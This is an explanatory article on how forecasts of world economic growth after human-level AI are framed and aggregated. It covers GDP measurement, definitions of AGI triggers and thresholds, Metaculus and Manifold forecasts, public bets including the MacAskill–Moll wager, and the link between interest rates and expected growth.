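# Forecasts of economic growth after human-level AI: how they are elicited, converted into annual rates and affected by population decline

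## Economic growth and why AI might change it

Economic growth is the increase in what an economy produces from one year to the next. World growth has averaged about 3% a year since 1900. Over the past decade, economists, AI researchers and forecasters have tried to work out how that rate would change if machines could do the work people do now. Some expect very little change, while others think the world economy might grow by 30% a year or more, enough to double it in under three years.

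### What the growth rate counts

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services that the world produces in a year. It is the same thing as world GDP. Tom Davidson, in a 2021 study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, gives two ways of arriving at it. One is to add up the value of everything people bought during the year. The other is to multiply heads by incomes:

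GWP = population × average income per person

The two roughly agree because one person's spending is another person's income. GWP doubles if either population or average income doubles while the other stays the same. It also rises if the world makes the same number of phones but the phones are better.

Rising prices also increase the money value of output, so economists take inflation out and call what remains real growth. Forecasts about AI concern this real rate. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world growth of 3.1% and inflation of 4.7% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Nordqvist (2026) points out in *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock* that the growth figure already excludes inflation. In money terms, the world economy would therefore grow by nearly 8%.

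Growth in GWP per person is roughly GWP growth minus population growth. If the population grows by 1% and average income by 2%, GWP grows by about 3%. If the population shrinks by 1% and average income still grows by 2%, GWP grows by about 1%. Any forecast of GWP growth therefore includes a population forecast, even if the forecaster hasn't thought about population.

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's study, the economist Anton Korinek began by asking "growth in what?", because economists designed GDP around human purposes. The question has little practical importance when growth is 3% a year, but it becomes harder to dismiss if machines come to do most of the production.

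### Compounding

An economy that grows at an annual rate g is (1 + g)^t times its starting size after t years and doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 25 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 | 1.6 |
| 3% | 23.4 | 2.1 |
| 4% | 17.7 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 10.8 |
| 30% | 2.6 | about 700 |

Even one extra percentage point of annual growth matters if it lasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* calculates that US real GDP would reach $54.7 trillion by 2050 if it grew at 3.5% a year, a quarter more than the $43.7 trillion it would reach at 2.5%.

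In another review of Davidson's study, the economist Benjamin Jones calculates that 30% annual growth in income per person would multiply incomes by about 1,000 over 25 years (he rounds the doubling time to two and a half years, which gives ten doublings). American incomes today are about 100 times the level at which people starve, so one generation would have to achieve a rise ten times as large as that of all human history. Jones thinks this very unlikely. Davidson replies that part of this growth is easier to imagine than it sounds, because some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while the world average income is about $10,000. Bringing everyone up to that level would be a hundredfold rise, or about 18 years of growth at 30%.

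### The long record

For nearly all of history, economic growth was too slow for anyone to notice in their lifetime. Davidson uses estimates in which gross world product took some 3,000 years to double ten thousand years ago, and still took centuries around 1700. By 1900 the doubling time had fallen to between 20 and 30 years, and it has stayed there. Before industrialization, living standards grew even more slowly than output. Human Progress' *Global income is rising* reports the historian Angus Maddison's estimates that average income was about $800 a year in the year 1 and $1,140 in 1800, both in 2011 dollars, which is growth of 0.02% a year. The IMF puts world economic growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecasts 3.4% for 2027, which is typical of the last century but far faster than growth over the previous 10,000 years.

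Estimates of early economic growth are unreliable. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only two serious attempts to estimate world growth over the very long run. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* extends a World Bank figure for 1990 backwards using growth rates from older datasets. But the broad pattern of growth does not depend on these estimates. Jones points out that people need a minimum income to stay alive, so early growth cannot have been fast for long. If average income had grown 2% a year to reach Maddison's figure of $1,140 in 1800, the average person in 1500 would have been living on $3 a year.

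Davidson takes the historical record as a reason not to dismiss another acceleration. Growth has already risen from something like 0.3% a year to 3%, so a further tenfold increase has some precedent. Jones objects that the ratio depends entirely on the starting point. The historical rise is a hundredfold if growth started at 0.03%, and infinite if it started at zero. Jones puts more trust in the absolute change, which was about three percentage points, and nobody has ever seen growth rise by thirty. Davidson concedes that the ratio is sensitive to the starting point and gives it less weight as a result, but replies that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out growth of 3%. That seems right, but although the record cannot exclude 30% growth, it gives little reason to expect it without a mechanism that would produce it.

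### Technology, capital and labour

Economists usually describe output as the product of three things: capital (machines, buildings, computers), labour, and how well the economy uses them. A common form is

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where Y is output, K capital and L labour. The exponents correspond to the shares of income that go to capital and to workers. In the United States workers get about 60%, the figure that Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, start from (this Jones is Charles, not Benjamin).

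The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined. It covers technology, organisation and everything else that lets the same people with the same equipment produce more. Economists can't observe it directly, so they compute its growth as what remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. If output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, then capital accounts for 1.2 points (0.4 × 3) and labour for 0.6, which leaves 1.2 points for TFP.

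Many AI forecasts are for total factor productivity (TFP) but are easily mistaken for forecasts of GDP. Higher TFP makes investment more worthwhile, so capital grows too, and in the long run output per worker rises about one and a half times as much as TFP. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists an OECD estimate that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in output per worker.

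An economy that grows only by building machines gets less extra output from each one it adds. With the formula above, doubling the stock of machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by 32%. Raising output by another 32% requires doubling the stock again, to four times the original. Davidson uses laptops as an example. Giving a billion laptops to the workers who would benefit most raises output, and giving out another billion raises it again, but by less. After ten billion, the next billion hardly matters, because a laptop needs somebody to use it and the number of people is limited.

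A better tool leaves this arrangement in place. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could eventually raise world GDP by 7% over a ten-year period, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth each year. Once everyone has adopted the tool, growth returns to its previous rate, but from a higher level of GDP.

A machine that can do a worker's whole job adds to L as well as K. In the extreme case, machines do everything, capital takes labour's place in the formula, the exponents add up to one, and output becomes A × K. Doubling the number of machines then doubles output, however many there are already. Owners can reinvest part of that output in more machines, which are as useful as the old ones because they don't need human operators. The growth rate then depends on how quickly machines pay for more machines, rather than on how fast the workforce or technology grows. Erdil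 and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), describe this kind of AI as an "accumulable" substitute for human labour, meaning that an economy can build up more of it by investing.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explains that accumulating capital can sustain long-run growth on its own if machines can replace workers easily enough, even if they are not perfect substitutes. If machines and workers mainly complement each other, long-run growth requires technology that keeps making labour more productive.

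AI might also speed up growth by producing ideas. Davidson argues that before about 1880, new ideas made it possible to feed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. This feedback loop ended when people in the richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier. AI systems that could do research might restore it, since better ideas would lead to better chips and software, and so to more AI systems and more ideas.

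The research organisation RAND simulated one economy in which AI only assists people and another in which it can replace them completely. Growth was faster in the second by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6, which would be an enormous change but is still far below 30%. RAND treats this estimate as an upper bound because it assumes that the advanced AI is safe and is deployed successfully.

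### Human-level AI

The arguments above depend on AI that can take over a job rather than help with it. "Human-level AI", or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, but definitions vary. In Davidson's later work for Open Philanthropy on the speed of AI progress, AGI can perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, use the term for systems that outperform the vast majority of current workers, especially in white-collar jobs. Neither definition requires robots that can do physical work, though such work is a large part of the economy.

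AI that can do a job will not necessarily be used to do it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047. Their date for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy the technology, was 2116. Both dates may well be too late, given how fast AI has advanced since the survey, but the 69-year gap shows that experts can expect a long delay between AI becoming capable of work and being used for it.

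### Why AI forecasters took up growth

People who worried about advanced AI began by talking about machines at least as intelligent as humans, rather than about GDP. This is hard to forecast because it invites arguments about what intelligence is. An older alternative was to describe AI in purely economic terms. Herbert Simon did this in 1965 when he discussed machines that could take over any human function in an organisation, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone recall in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

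Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much AI would matter rather than how human it would be. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, therefore explicitly defined "transformative AI" by its impact, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Readers tended to underestimate how large a change he meant. In a later note, Open Philanthropy attributed this to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller.

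A numerical definition of transformative AI prevents that sort of misunderstanding. Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* set the threshold at a tenfold acceleration of world growth, by analogy with the Industrial Revolution. At today's rates, that means growth of 20–30% a year. The user nostramus later copied the definition into a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The definition also allowed evidence from outside AI to count against Cotra's forecast. She thought transformative AI was about 80% likely by 2100, an estimate that had to be wrong if economists had good grounds for expecting 3% growth until then. Davidson undertook his study partly to find out whether they did, and concluded that they did not.

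Translating Karnofsky's definition into GWP growth left part of it out, though. His definition also covered, for instance, AI surveillance powerful enough to remake society, which could happen without GWP growing any faster.

### From 3% to 30%

Published estimates vary widely. The lowest in Cunningham's table is from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade. The highest is from a simulation by Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, in which world growth reaches 30% a year by 2035. Korinek and Donghyun Suh get about 18% in a scenario where full automation takes twenty years. Davidson is hard to place in this range because he gives at least a 10% chance to 30% growth this century, and at least a 25% chance to growth slowing so much that the world economy takes about 50 years to double.

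These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Acemoglu's covers TFP over the next ten years, while Epoch's model covers output once machines do a large share of all work. The model's results are also simulations rather than predictions, and Erdil has said that he does not personally expect growth of 30% a year in the United States over the next decade, whatever his model produces.

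But the gap remains in a fairer comparison. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI experts and others how fast the American economy would grow if AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The experts' median answer was around 4% a year. Korinek and colleagues also modelled the American economy. In their most extreme scenario, to which they attach no probability, AI is actually doing almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, robotics does not progress rapidly, and growth reaches 15%. Karger and colleagues' scenario assumes more capable AI, yet the experts' median forecast is roughly a quarter of that growth.

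## How the questions are worded: the trigger, the measure, the threshold and the window

Forecasters disagree about growth partly because they answer different questions. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed* (2020) asks whether world GDP will then "grow by at least 30.0% in any of the subsequent 15 years". The trigger is the development of human-level AI, the measure is world GDP, the threshold is 30% growth in a single year, and the window is the 15 years after the trigger. Changing any of these can change a forecaster's answer, even if the forecaster still expects the same future.

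### The trigger

Metaculus has two main questions about when general AI will arrive, each with a different test. For "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell from conversation whether they are talking to a machine or a person. It must also score 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile in the maths section of the SAT, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

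According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted all of these conditions except the Atari game as met by February 2026. But he credits the successes to three different models (GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4), and Metaculus requires a single system to meet every condition. The rules also require that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, and AI companies have little reason to disclose whether theirs does. This trigger could therefore come well after AI has the required abilities.

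The tougher question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Its criteria, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces, include a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which the judges do their best to identify the machine. The system must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions and average 90% on a large set of exam questions. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The copy adds a minimum of 75% in every exam subject and gives the programming condition, which is to solve 90% of interview-level problems at the first attempt.

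Median forecasts on Metaculus have put weakly general AI in September 2027 and general AI, the tougher question, in November 2030. The median for general AI has since moved earlier, to April 2030.

Neither question depends on what the AI costs or whether anyone uses it. A single demonstration is enough for the tougher Turing test and for the model car, so the question's time window could start while the system was still too expensive to employ. The definitions in Davidson and in Karger and colleagues are closer to the labour market because they compare AI with people doing their jobs. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% for "yes", although the market is tiny and its author will settle it by personal judgement.

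An early trigger can make a forecast look much more cautious than it is. Suppose a forecaster expects the world economy to grow by 3%, 3%, 4%, 6%, 9%, 14%, 20% and 22% in the eight years from 2028 to 2035. Their forecast for average growth in the five years after AGI should be 5% if the trigger comes at the end of 2027 and 14% if it comes at the end of 2030.

A trigger can also come too late. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) asks when world GDP will first be 25% higher than in every previous year, and allows negative answers. The pooled forecast gives about a one-in-four chance that this happens at least a year and a half before AGI. In that case, a question about the years after AGI would miss the start of the acceleration, and perhaps all of it if the boom were short.

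Barnett asked forecasters, *What will be the real world GDP on the year AGI is deployed*? Their median was $166 trillion, but the upper quartile was $410 trillion. The higher figure could mean that AGI arrives decades later, or that growth accelerates sharply before AGI arrives.

According to GeekWire's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella has a formula to gauge the long-term success* (2025), Nadella would say that AGI had arrived when "the developed world is growing at 10%". This test may be a good way to check AI companies' claims, but it can't serve as the trigger for a growth forecast, because it already specifies how fast rich countries would be growing when AGI arrived.

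Cotra's definition of transformative AI has a milder version of this problem. In the passage that nostramus quotes, the software must be able to raise growth tenfold if people use it wherever it would be profitable. Software could meet that definition while regulation or slow adoption kept actual growth at 5%, so the definition settles much of the question of growth after transformative AI, but not all of it.

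Some questions add a further condition. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions, assumes unless otherwise indicated that AGI does not cause human extinction. Its growth forecast therefore excludes extinction scenarios, and including them would lower the average.

### The threshold

In his study for Open Philanthropy, Davidson set the threshold at ten times today's growth rate. This continues a pattern that Benjamin Jones questioned, in which growth rose tenfold from 0.03% to 0.3% over thousands of years, then tenfold again to 3% over a few hundred.

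Cotra based her 20–30% on a shorter stretch of history. She put world growth at about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% after 1850, and multiplied a current rate of 2–3% by the same factor of ten. Her range therefore differs from Davidson's 30% mainly because they assume different rates of normal growth today. However, Cotra's definition requires the world economy to more than double within four years of the software's development, and the original acceleration took around 150 years. A second Industrial Revolution as large as the first but just as slow would not meet her definition.

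Other forecasters ask about a doubling of world output in four years. That requires average growth of

2^(1/4) − 1 = 18.9% a year,

slightly below Cotra's range. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used this measure to define a "slow takeoff", in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it ever doubles in a single year. He wanted to distinguish a world that gets some warning from one where everything happens at once. A commenter on *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, an essay by the economist Eli Dourado, pointed out that AI could also improve gradually without much economic effect, and GDP would then give no warning.

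Metaculus' 25% threshold is the midpoint of Cotra's range. Growth of 15% a year, which doubles output in five years, is a threshold in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest between subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions). It is also the threshold in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a wager between the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others on real GDP per person in the United States up to the end of 2033. GDP per person there has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, so 15% is seven or eight times the normal rate. A single country can grow faster than 15% a year, as the United States did while it mobilised for the Second World War.

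Nadella chose 10% growth because it "may have been the peak of the Industrial Revolution", but Cotra's figures suggest that the peak was about a tenth of that. Growth of 10% is closer to China's best decades, and Davidson notes that China achieved it by catching up with richer countries. Rich countries can't grow this way, so 10% growth there would still be extraordinary.

### The window

A question about the fastest year within a long window can mislead readers about how much the economy grows over the whole window. If output grows by 30% in one year after AGI and by 3% in each of the other fourteen, the 2020 Metaculus question resolves "yes", although the economy only doubles in 15 years. If output instead grows by 20% every year, the question resolves "no", although the economy becomes 15 times larger.

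Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth?* (2024) avoids this by asking for a rate, on a scale from −5% to 100%. Steady growth of 20% then counts as 20%. But an average can't distinguish an economy that is still accelerating in the fifth year from one that boomed once and returned to normal. Five years may also be too short for firms to build the factories and power stations that fast growth would need. The site has scheduled the question to resolve at the start of 2036, which leaves a full five years only if AGI arrives by the end of 2030.

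Davidson asks whether growth will exceed 30% in any year up to 2100, regardless of whether human-level AI arrives. He multiplies a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that explosive growth follows, which gives more than 10%. Only the one-in-three figure is comparable with an answer to the 2020 Metaculus question. Elsewhere in the study, Davidson puts the unconditional chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%, but *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites that figure as conditional on advanced AI.

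Averages over a whole century are harder still to compare with thresholds. Davidson cites a survey in which every expert was 90% sure that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. An average that low could still include a few years of explosive growth. For example, 80 years with growth of 2% in 75 of them and 30% in the other five would average only 3.6%. Davidson still thinks the experts gave explosive growth a very low probability, judging by the narrow spread of their answers, but notes that nobody asked them about it directly.

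### Rebounds after a collapse

Growth can be very fast when an economy recovers from a disaster, for example if world output falls by 30% and returns to its old level a year later.

| Year | World output | Growth on previous year | Compared with earlier peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 70 | −30% | −30% |
| 3 | 100 | +43% | 0% |
| 4 | 103 | +3% | +3% |

A rule that compares each year with the one before would count the recovery from a large enough collapse as explosive growth, even if the world were no richer than before the collapse. To prevent this, Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year* requires gross world product (GWP) to be "greater than 130% of the highest GWP recorded for any year prior". If the highest figure up to 2025 were $100 trillion, output in 2026 would have to exceed $130 trillion. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth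 in the same way. One commenter on the Manifold question estimated that the world economy grew by only 2.6% in 2021 by this standard, because much of that year's growth made up for output lost in the pandemic.

The rule delays a "yes" if a real boom follows a collapse. Suppose output falls from 100 to 70 and then grows by 30% a year, to 91, 118 and 154. Only the third year qualifies, because 91 is below the old peak and 118 is only 18% above it. A two-year delay matters little in a window that runs to 2100, but it could decide a bet that ends in 2033.

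Four-year doublings need a similar rule. If output halves and then recovers within four years, it has doubled in the literal sense.

MacAskill, Moll and the others also added a rebound clause to their bet, but use quarterly figures. Output per person in some quarter must be at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. This test counts bursts of growth that calendar-year averages would hide. If output per person is flat until the third quarter of one year, rises by 15% over the next four quarters and then stops rising, the fast-growth side wins. The annual averages would show growth of only about 11%, because the burst straddles two calendar years.

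### The measure

World growth is an average, so a boom in one country shows up in it only slowly. If a country that produces a quarter of world output starts growing at 30% a year while everyone else continues at 3%, world growth in the first year is a little under 10%. The world rate climbs as that country's share of output grows, but it takes about eleven years to reach 25% and never quite reaches 30%. The same boom would settle a bet on that country's GDP within a year. The difference matters for Nadella's test, which he has given in two forms. GeekWire reports him referring to the developed world, while in Futurism's *Popping Balloons* the benchmark is "the world growing at 10 percent".

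Measured world growth also depends on how economists convert each country's output into dollars. They can use market exchange rates or purchasing-power prices, which account for a dollar buying more in poorer countries. Rich countries produce roughly 60% of world output at market rates and 40% at purchasing-power prices. If AI made rich countries grow by 50% in a year while the rest grew by 5%, world growth would be 32% at market rates and 23% at purchasing-power prices. The answer to a question with a 30% threshold would then depend on which measure its author meant.

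The Manifold question accepts data from the World Bank, the IMF, the United Nations or another highly credible institution. The IMF's headline growth rate uses purchasing-power weights and the World Bank's uses market exchange rates, so the two can differ. Any one source is enough for a "yes", which makes that answer slightly more likely, although the question's author reserves the right to exclude figures that seem unreliable.

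Forecasters also need to know whether the question adjusts for inflation. Manifold's *When AI has achieved AGI, will U.S. nominal GDP at least double*, which has a ten-year window, does not. Doubling in ten years requires nominal growth of 7.2% a year, which is real growth of about 5% if inflation is 2%, but only about 3% if inflation is 4%. The question's trigger is just as loose, since it requires only a "widely recognized" public announcement that AI has reached AGI or can pass a Turing test.

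The answer to a question about output per person depends on who counts as a person. The parties to the 2026 bet agreed to count only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be world GDP per capita* (2024) has two versions, one counting only biological humans and one also counting digital humans.

Statisticians revise GDP estimates for years, so the bet uses a single series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and settles as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties use the bureau's third estimate for that quarter. Later revisions don't change the result.

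### What GDP would record

GDP values goods and services at the prices people pay for them, so it may record little of what AI produces if AI becomes very cheap. Suppose AI services make up 5% of spending, and every year the quantity used doubles and the price halves, while nothing else in the economy changes. Real growth is then 5% at last year's prices and 2.6% at this year's. American statisticians in effect average the two, which gives 3.8%. AI output could therefore double every year indefinitely while GDP growth stayed below 4%. If the services were free, they would add nothing to GDP directly, although GDP would still rise if companies used them to produce more of what they sell.

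New products cause a related problem. Statisticians can track a product's falling price only once it is in their sample, so they miss much of what people gain when it first appears. Erdil and Besiroglu try to deal with this by assuming, in their definition of explosive growth, that statistical agencies work under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies, include new kinds of products, and collect data often enough. That makes their threshold easier to reach than one based on what the agencies actually publish, because an economy growing by 30% a year would put those agencies under enormous strain.

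Korinek has a more basic objection. GDP counts final goods, which people consume or firms invest in. An AI system runs on electricity and server maintenance, which mostly count as intermediate goods and so don't add to GDP themselves. Korinek compares humans and AIs to the inhabitants of two islands. The humans sell oil to the AIs, whose technology improves twofold every year, and receive wonderful services in return. But those services are a small part of what the humans consume, and the AIs' demand keeps driving up the price of energy. Human GDP grows modestly while the AIs' own measure of output nearly doubles each year. Korinek called this one of his central scenarios and thought that real human GDP might fall.

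The argument is a good reason to expect GDP to grow less than AI activity, but it doesn't rule out 30% growth. As Korinek notes, a new server farm counts towards GDP because it is an investment. In the models that produce explosive growth, machines build more machines, and most of those would also count as investment. Korinek's scenario is more likely if AI expands mainly by running better software on existing computers, or if its owners spend their income on electricity rather than new equipment.

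## Forecasts from online communities, bets and interest rates

Anyone can open an account on Metaculus and answer its growth questions, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. Forecasters give a probability for yes-or-no questions. For questions about a number or a date, they draw a probability distribution, which can combine up to five curves. Their forecast stands unless they revise or withdraw it before the question closes.

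People who cite Metaculus usually quote its community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The site illustrates it with three imaginary forecasters. Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. Cedar then joins with 20%, and it drops to 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it falls to 50%, although nobody has revised a forecast.

Forecasters mostly compete for points, which come from a logarithmic score, ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Statisticians call such a score "proper" because forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of predicting how likely a fair die is to land on six. Answering 5% or 30% earns a worse score on average than answering with the true probability, about 17%.

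### The current forecasts

In October 2025 the answer to Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) was 58%. The site's main growth forecasts are:

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will world GDP grow by 30% in some year within 15 years of human-level AI? | 58% | 174 | October 2025 |
| How many years after AGI will world GDP first be 25% above its previous peak? | 3.35 | 69 | July 2026 |
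| How fast will world GDP grow on average, five years after AGI? | 7.64% | 33 | November 2025 |
| When will world GDP first exceed 130% of its previous peak? | January 2055 | 114 | October 2025 |

The last question doesn't assume AGI, and the forecasts for it vary very widely, with a one-in-four chance that 30% growth happens by December 2035 and a one-in-four chance that it happens after 2123 or never. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 43% chance that world output would double within some four-year period before 2050.

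In mid-2025, the median forecast for growth five years after AGI moved between about 7.6% and 9.4%, based on about 33 forecasters. That median is hard to reconcile with growth reaching 25% little more than three years after AGI.

Manifold has comparable markets, including one on 30% growth in a single year and one on US GDP doubling within ten years of AGI. Users buy shares that pay out in play money if their prediction is right, so confident users can stake more and move the price further.

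### How much weight these forecasts deserve

Metaculus doesn't give confident forecasters more weight. A commenter quoted in *Metaculus and medians* objects that "you can't size your bets", so someone who knows nothing about a topic has as much influence as an expert. But taking the median of the forecasts also keeps one absurd forecast from distorting the combined forecast.

Giving more weight to the best forecasters seems to help surprisingly little. Metaculus explains that its second forecast, since retired, gave more weight to people with better track records and pushed the result towards 0% or 100% to correct for excessive caution. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better) was 0.107, against 0.108 for the ordinary community prediction. The community prediction has also been more accurate on average than Manifold's prices on questions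 that appeared on both sites.

A more serious problem is that the forecasters are self-selected. People who choose to forecast what happens after AGI probably take the idea more seriously than most economists do. Averaging cancels out individual mistakes, but as Metaculus notes, this works only if "the whole group is not biased in the same way". Adding more forecasters of the same sort wouldn't fix this. The sample is also small, and a few new forecasts can noticeably move a median of 33 people.

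Old forecasts are a problem too. In October 2025, the median forecast of 65 people on Metaculus was that 25% growth would come 3.36 years after AGI. By July 2026, there were 69 forecasters and the median was 3.35 years, even though AI had improved a lot in between. This might be reasonable, because faster progress can bring AGI forward without changing what happens afterwards. But it could also mean that hardly anyone returned to the question, in which case giving recent forecasts more weight wouldn't help much.

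Metaculus's track record is little evidence of how accurate its forecasts are on questions that take decades to settle. niplav analysed two sets of about 45,000 forecasts each, one from Metaculus and one from a similar site, PredictionBook, made between a day and ten years before the answer was known. Forecasts made long in advance were generally less accurate, although the two sites' results partly disagreed. Ten years is short compared with the span of the 30% growth question, which opened in 2020, accepts forecasts until 2061 and is due to resolve in 2100.

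### Payouts after AGI

A forecaster who wants points has little reason to spend a week thinking about that question. Metaculus averages scores over the whole period in which a question was due to stay open, and counts any time after an early resolution as zero. Someone who had said 58% since January 2020 would get about 21 points if the question resolved "yes" after it closed, but only about 8 if 30% growth settled it at the end of 2035. The rule stops people from gaining by forecasting a high probability early on, when only a "yes" can settle the question, but it also makes an early boom even less rewarding to predict.

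The risk of human extinction could also push forecasts up, because nobody would be left to award the points. Suppose someone thinks that AGI has a 40% chance of causing explosive growth, a 40% chance of leaving growth below 30%, and a 20% chance of killing everyone before growth takes off. Their honest answer is 40%, but if they only care about their score, they should ignore the futures in which everyone dies and answer 50%.

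How much weak incentives matter depends on why people forecast. Metaculus describes its community as "often inspired by altruistic causes", and people who want to inform others can try to be right without expecting a reward in 2100. Most of them also answer many shorter questions, where carelessness lowers their scores. Weak incentives mainly make forecasts noisier. They bias the median only if they affect optimists and pessimists differently, as in the extinction example.

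Real-money markets can misprice distant events if they hold traders' money without paying interest. Suppose a "yes" share in a market on explosive growth by 2100 costs 10 cents, and a trader is certain that the answer is "no". They can buy "no" for 90 cents and receive a dollar in 2100, a total return of 11%. If they instead invested the 90 cents at 2.75% a year above inflation, it would grow about sevenfold. The market can therefore stay at 10% even if nobody believes that probability.

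Bets by people who expect a boom have the opposite bias. If they win, the boom will probably have made them much richer, so they will have less use for the money. They should therefore demand better odds than their beliefs alone would suggest, and their bets will make explosive growth look less likely than they think it is.

### The 2026 wager

The bet that MacAskill, Moll and others agreed on X in August 2026, on 15% growth in US GDP per person by the end of 2033, avoids some of these problems. Moll's page, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, lists three separate bets:

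| For fast growth | Stake | Against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

In total, $60,000 stands against $240,000. At these odds of four to one, the fast-growth side breaks even if it has a 20% chance of winning:

60,000 / (60,000 + 240,000) = 20%

If both sides bet according to their beliefs, MacAskill's side thinks the chance is above 20% and Moll's side thinks it is below, so the implied probability isn't necessarily anyone's forecast. Moll's own figure is probably far lower. A few weeks later, Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, called growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10–15 years and suggested 4–5% as a baseline, even though they expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding. They also report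 that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI could push growth to 10–15%. Someone who agreed with him might still lose money on the fast-growth side, because the bet's threshold is at the top of his range.

Waiting costs the parties very little, because they rely on each other's reputations instead of locking up money, and they will adjust the stakes for inflation. The bet also settles as soon as the 15% is reached, which limits how much rising incomes can reduce the value of the winnings. If a dollar loses value in proportion to income, a 15% rise in income makes MacAskill's $40,000 worth about $34,800 in today's terms. He would then need a 22% chance of winning to break even, rather than 20%. If he expected incomes to have doubled by the time the money was spent, he would need 33%. His winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or existential risk, chosen by Moll, and such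 a charity might not be able to do as much good with the money after the boom had begun.

Later reports describe a larger wager. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), which relies on a summary by the economist Arnold Kling, reports that Moll is risking $80,000 to win $20,000. It lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson on Moll's. Neither Patel nor Hanson appears in the August terms, so Moll may have made more bets at the same odds.

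The economics blog Marginal Revolution usually calls a bet "a tax on bullshit", but its post *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes both sides as sincere and favours Moll's side. A bet between five people can show little more than their sincerity, because they chose the odds themselves and there was no wider market of traders to correct them.

Other bets allow more time. Matthew Barnett has bet Ted Sanders that by 2043 either gross world product or world energy consumption will exceed 130% of its previous peak in a single year, according to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. Including energy gives Barnett a way to win if GDP doesn't reflect what AI produces. The economist Bryan Caplan, who offered Barnett a similar bet, has bet Holden Karnofsky that world output won't change dramatically by the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if it does, whether output rises or falls.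 In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to judge output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", which avoids disputes over GDP statistics but makes Caplan the judge of his own bet.

### How interest rates contain a growth forecast

The bond market is vastly larger than any of these bets, and its prices depend partly on how fast investors expect the economy to grow. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. Borrowers then have to offer higher interest to attract lenders. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

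r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate and g is growth in consumption per person. ρ measures how strongly people prefer to consume now rather than later, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar falls in value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

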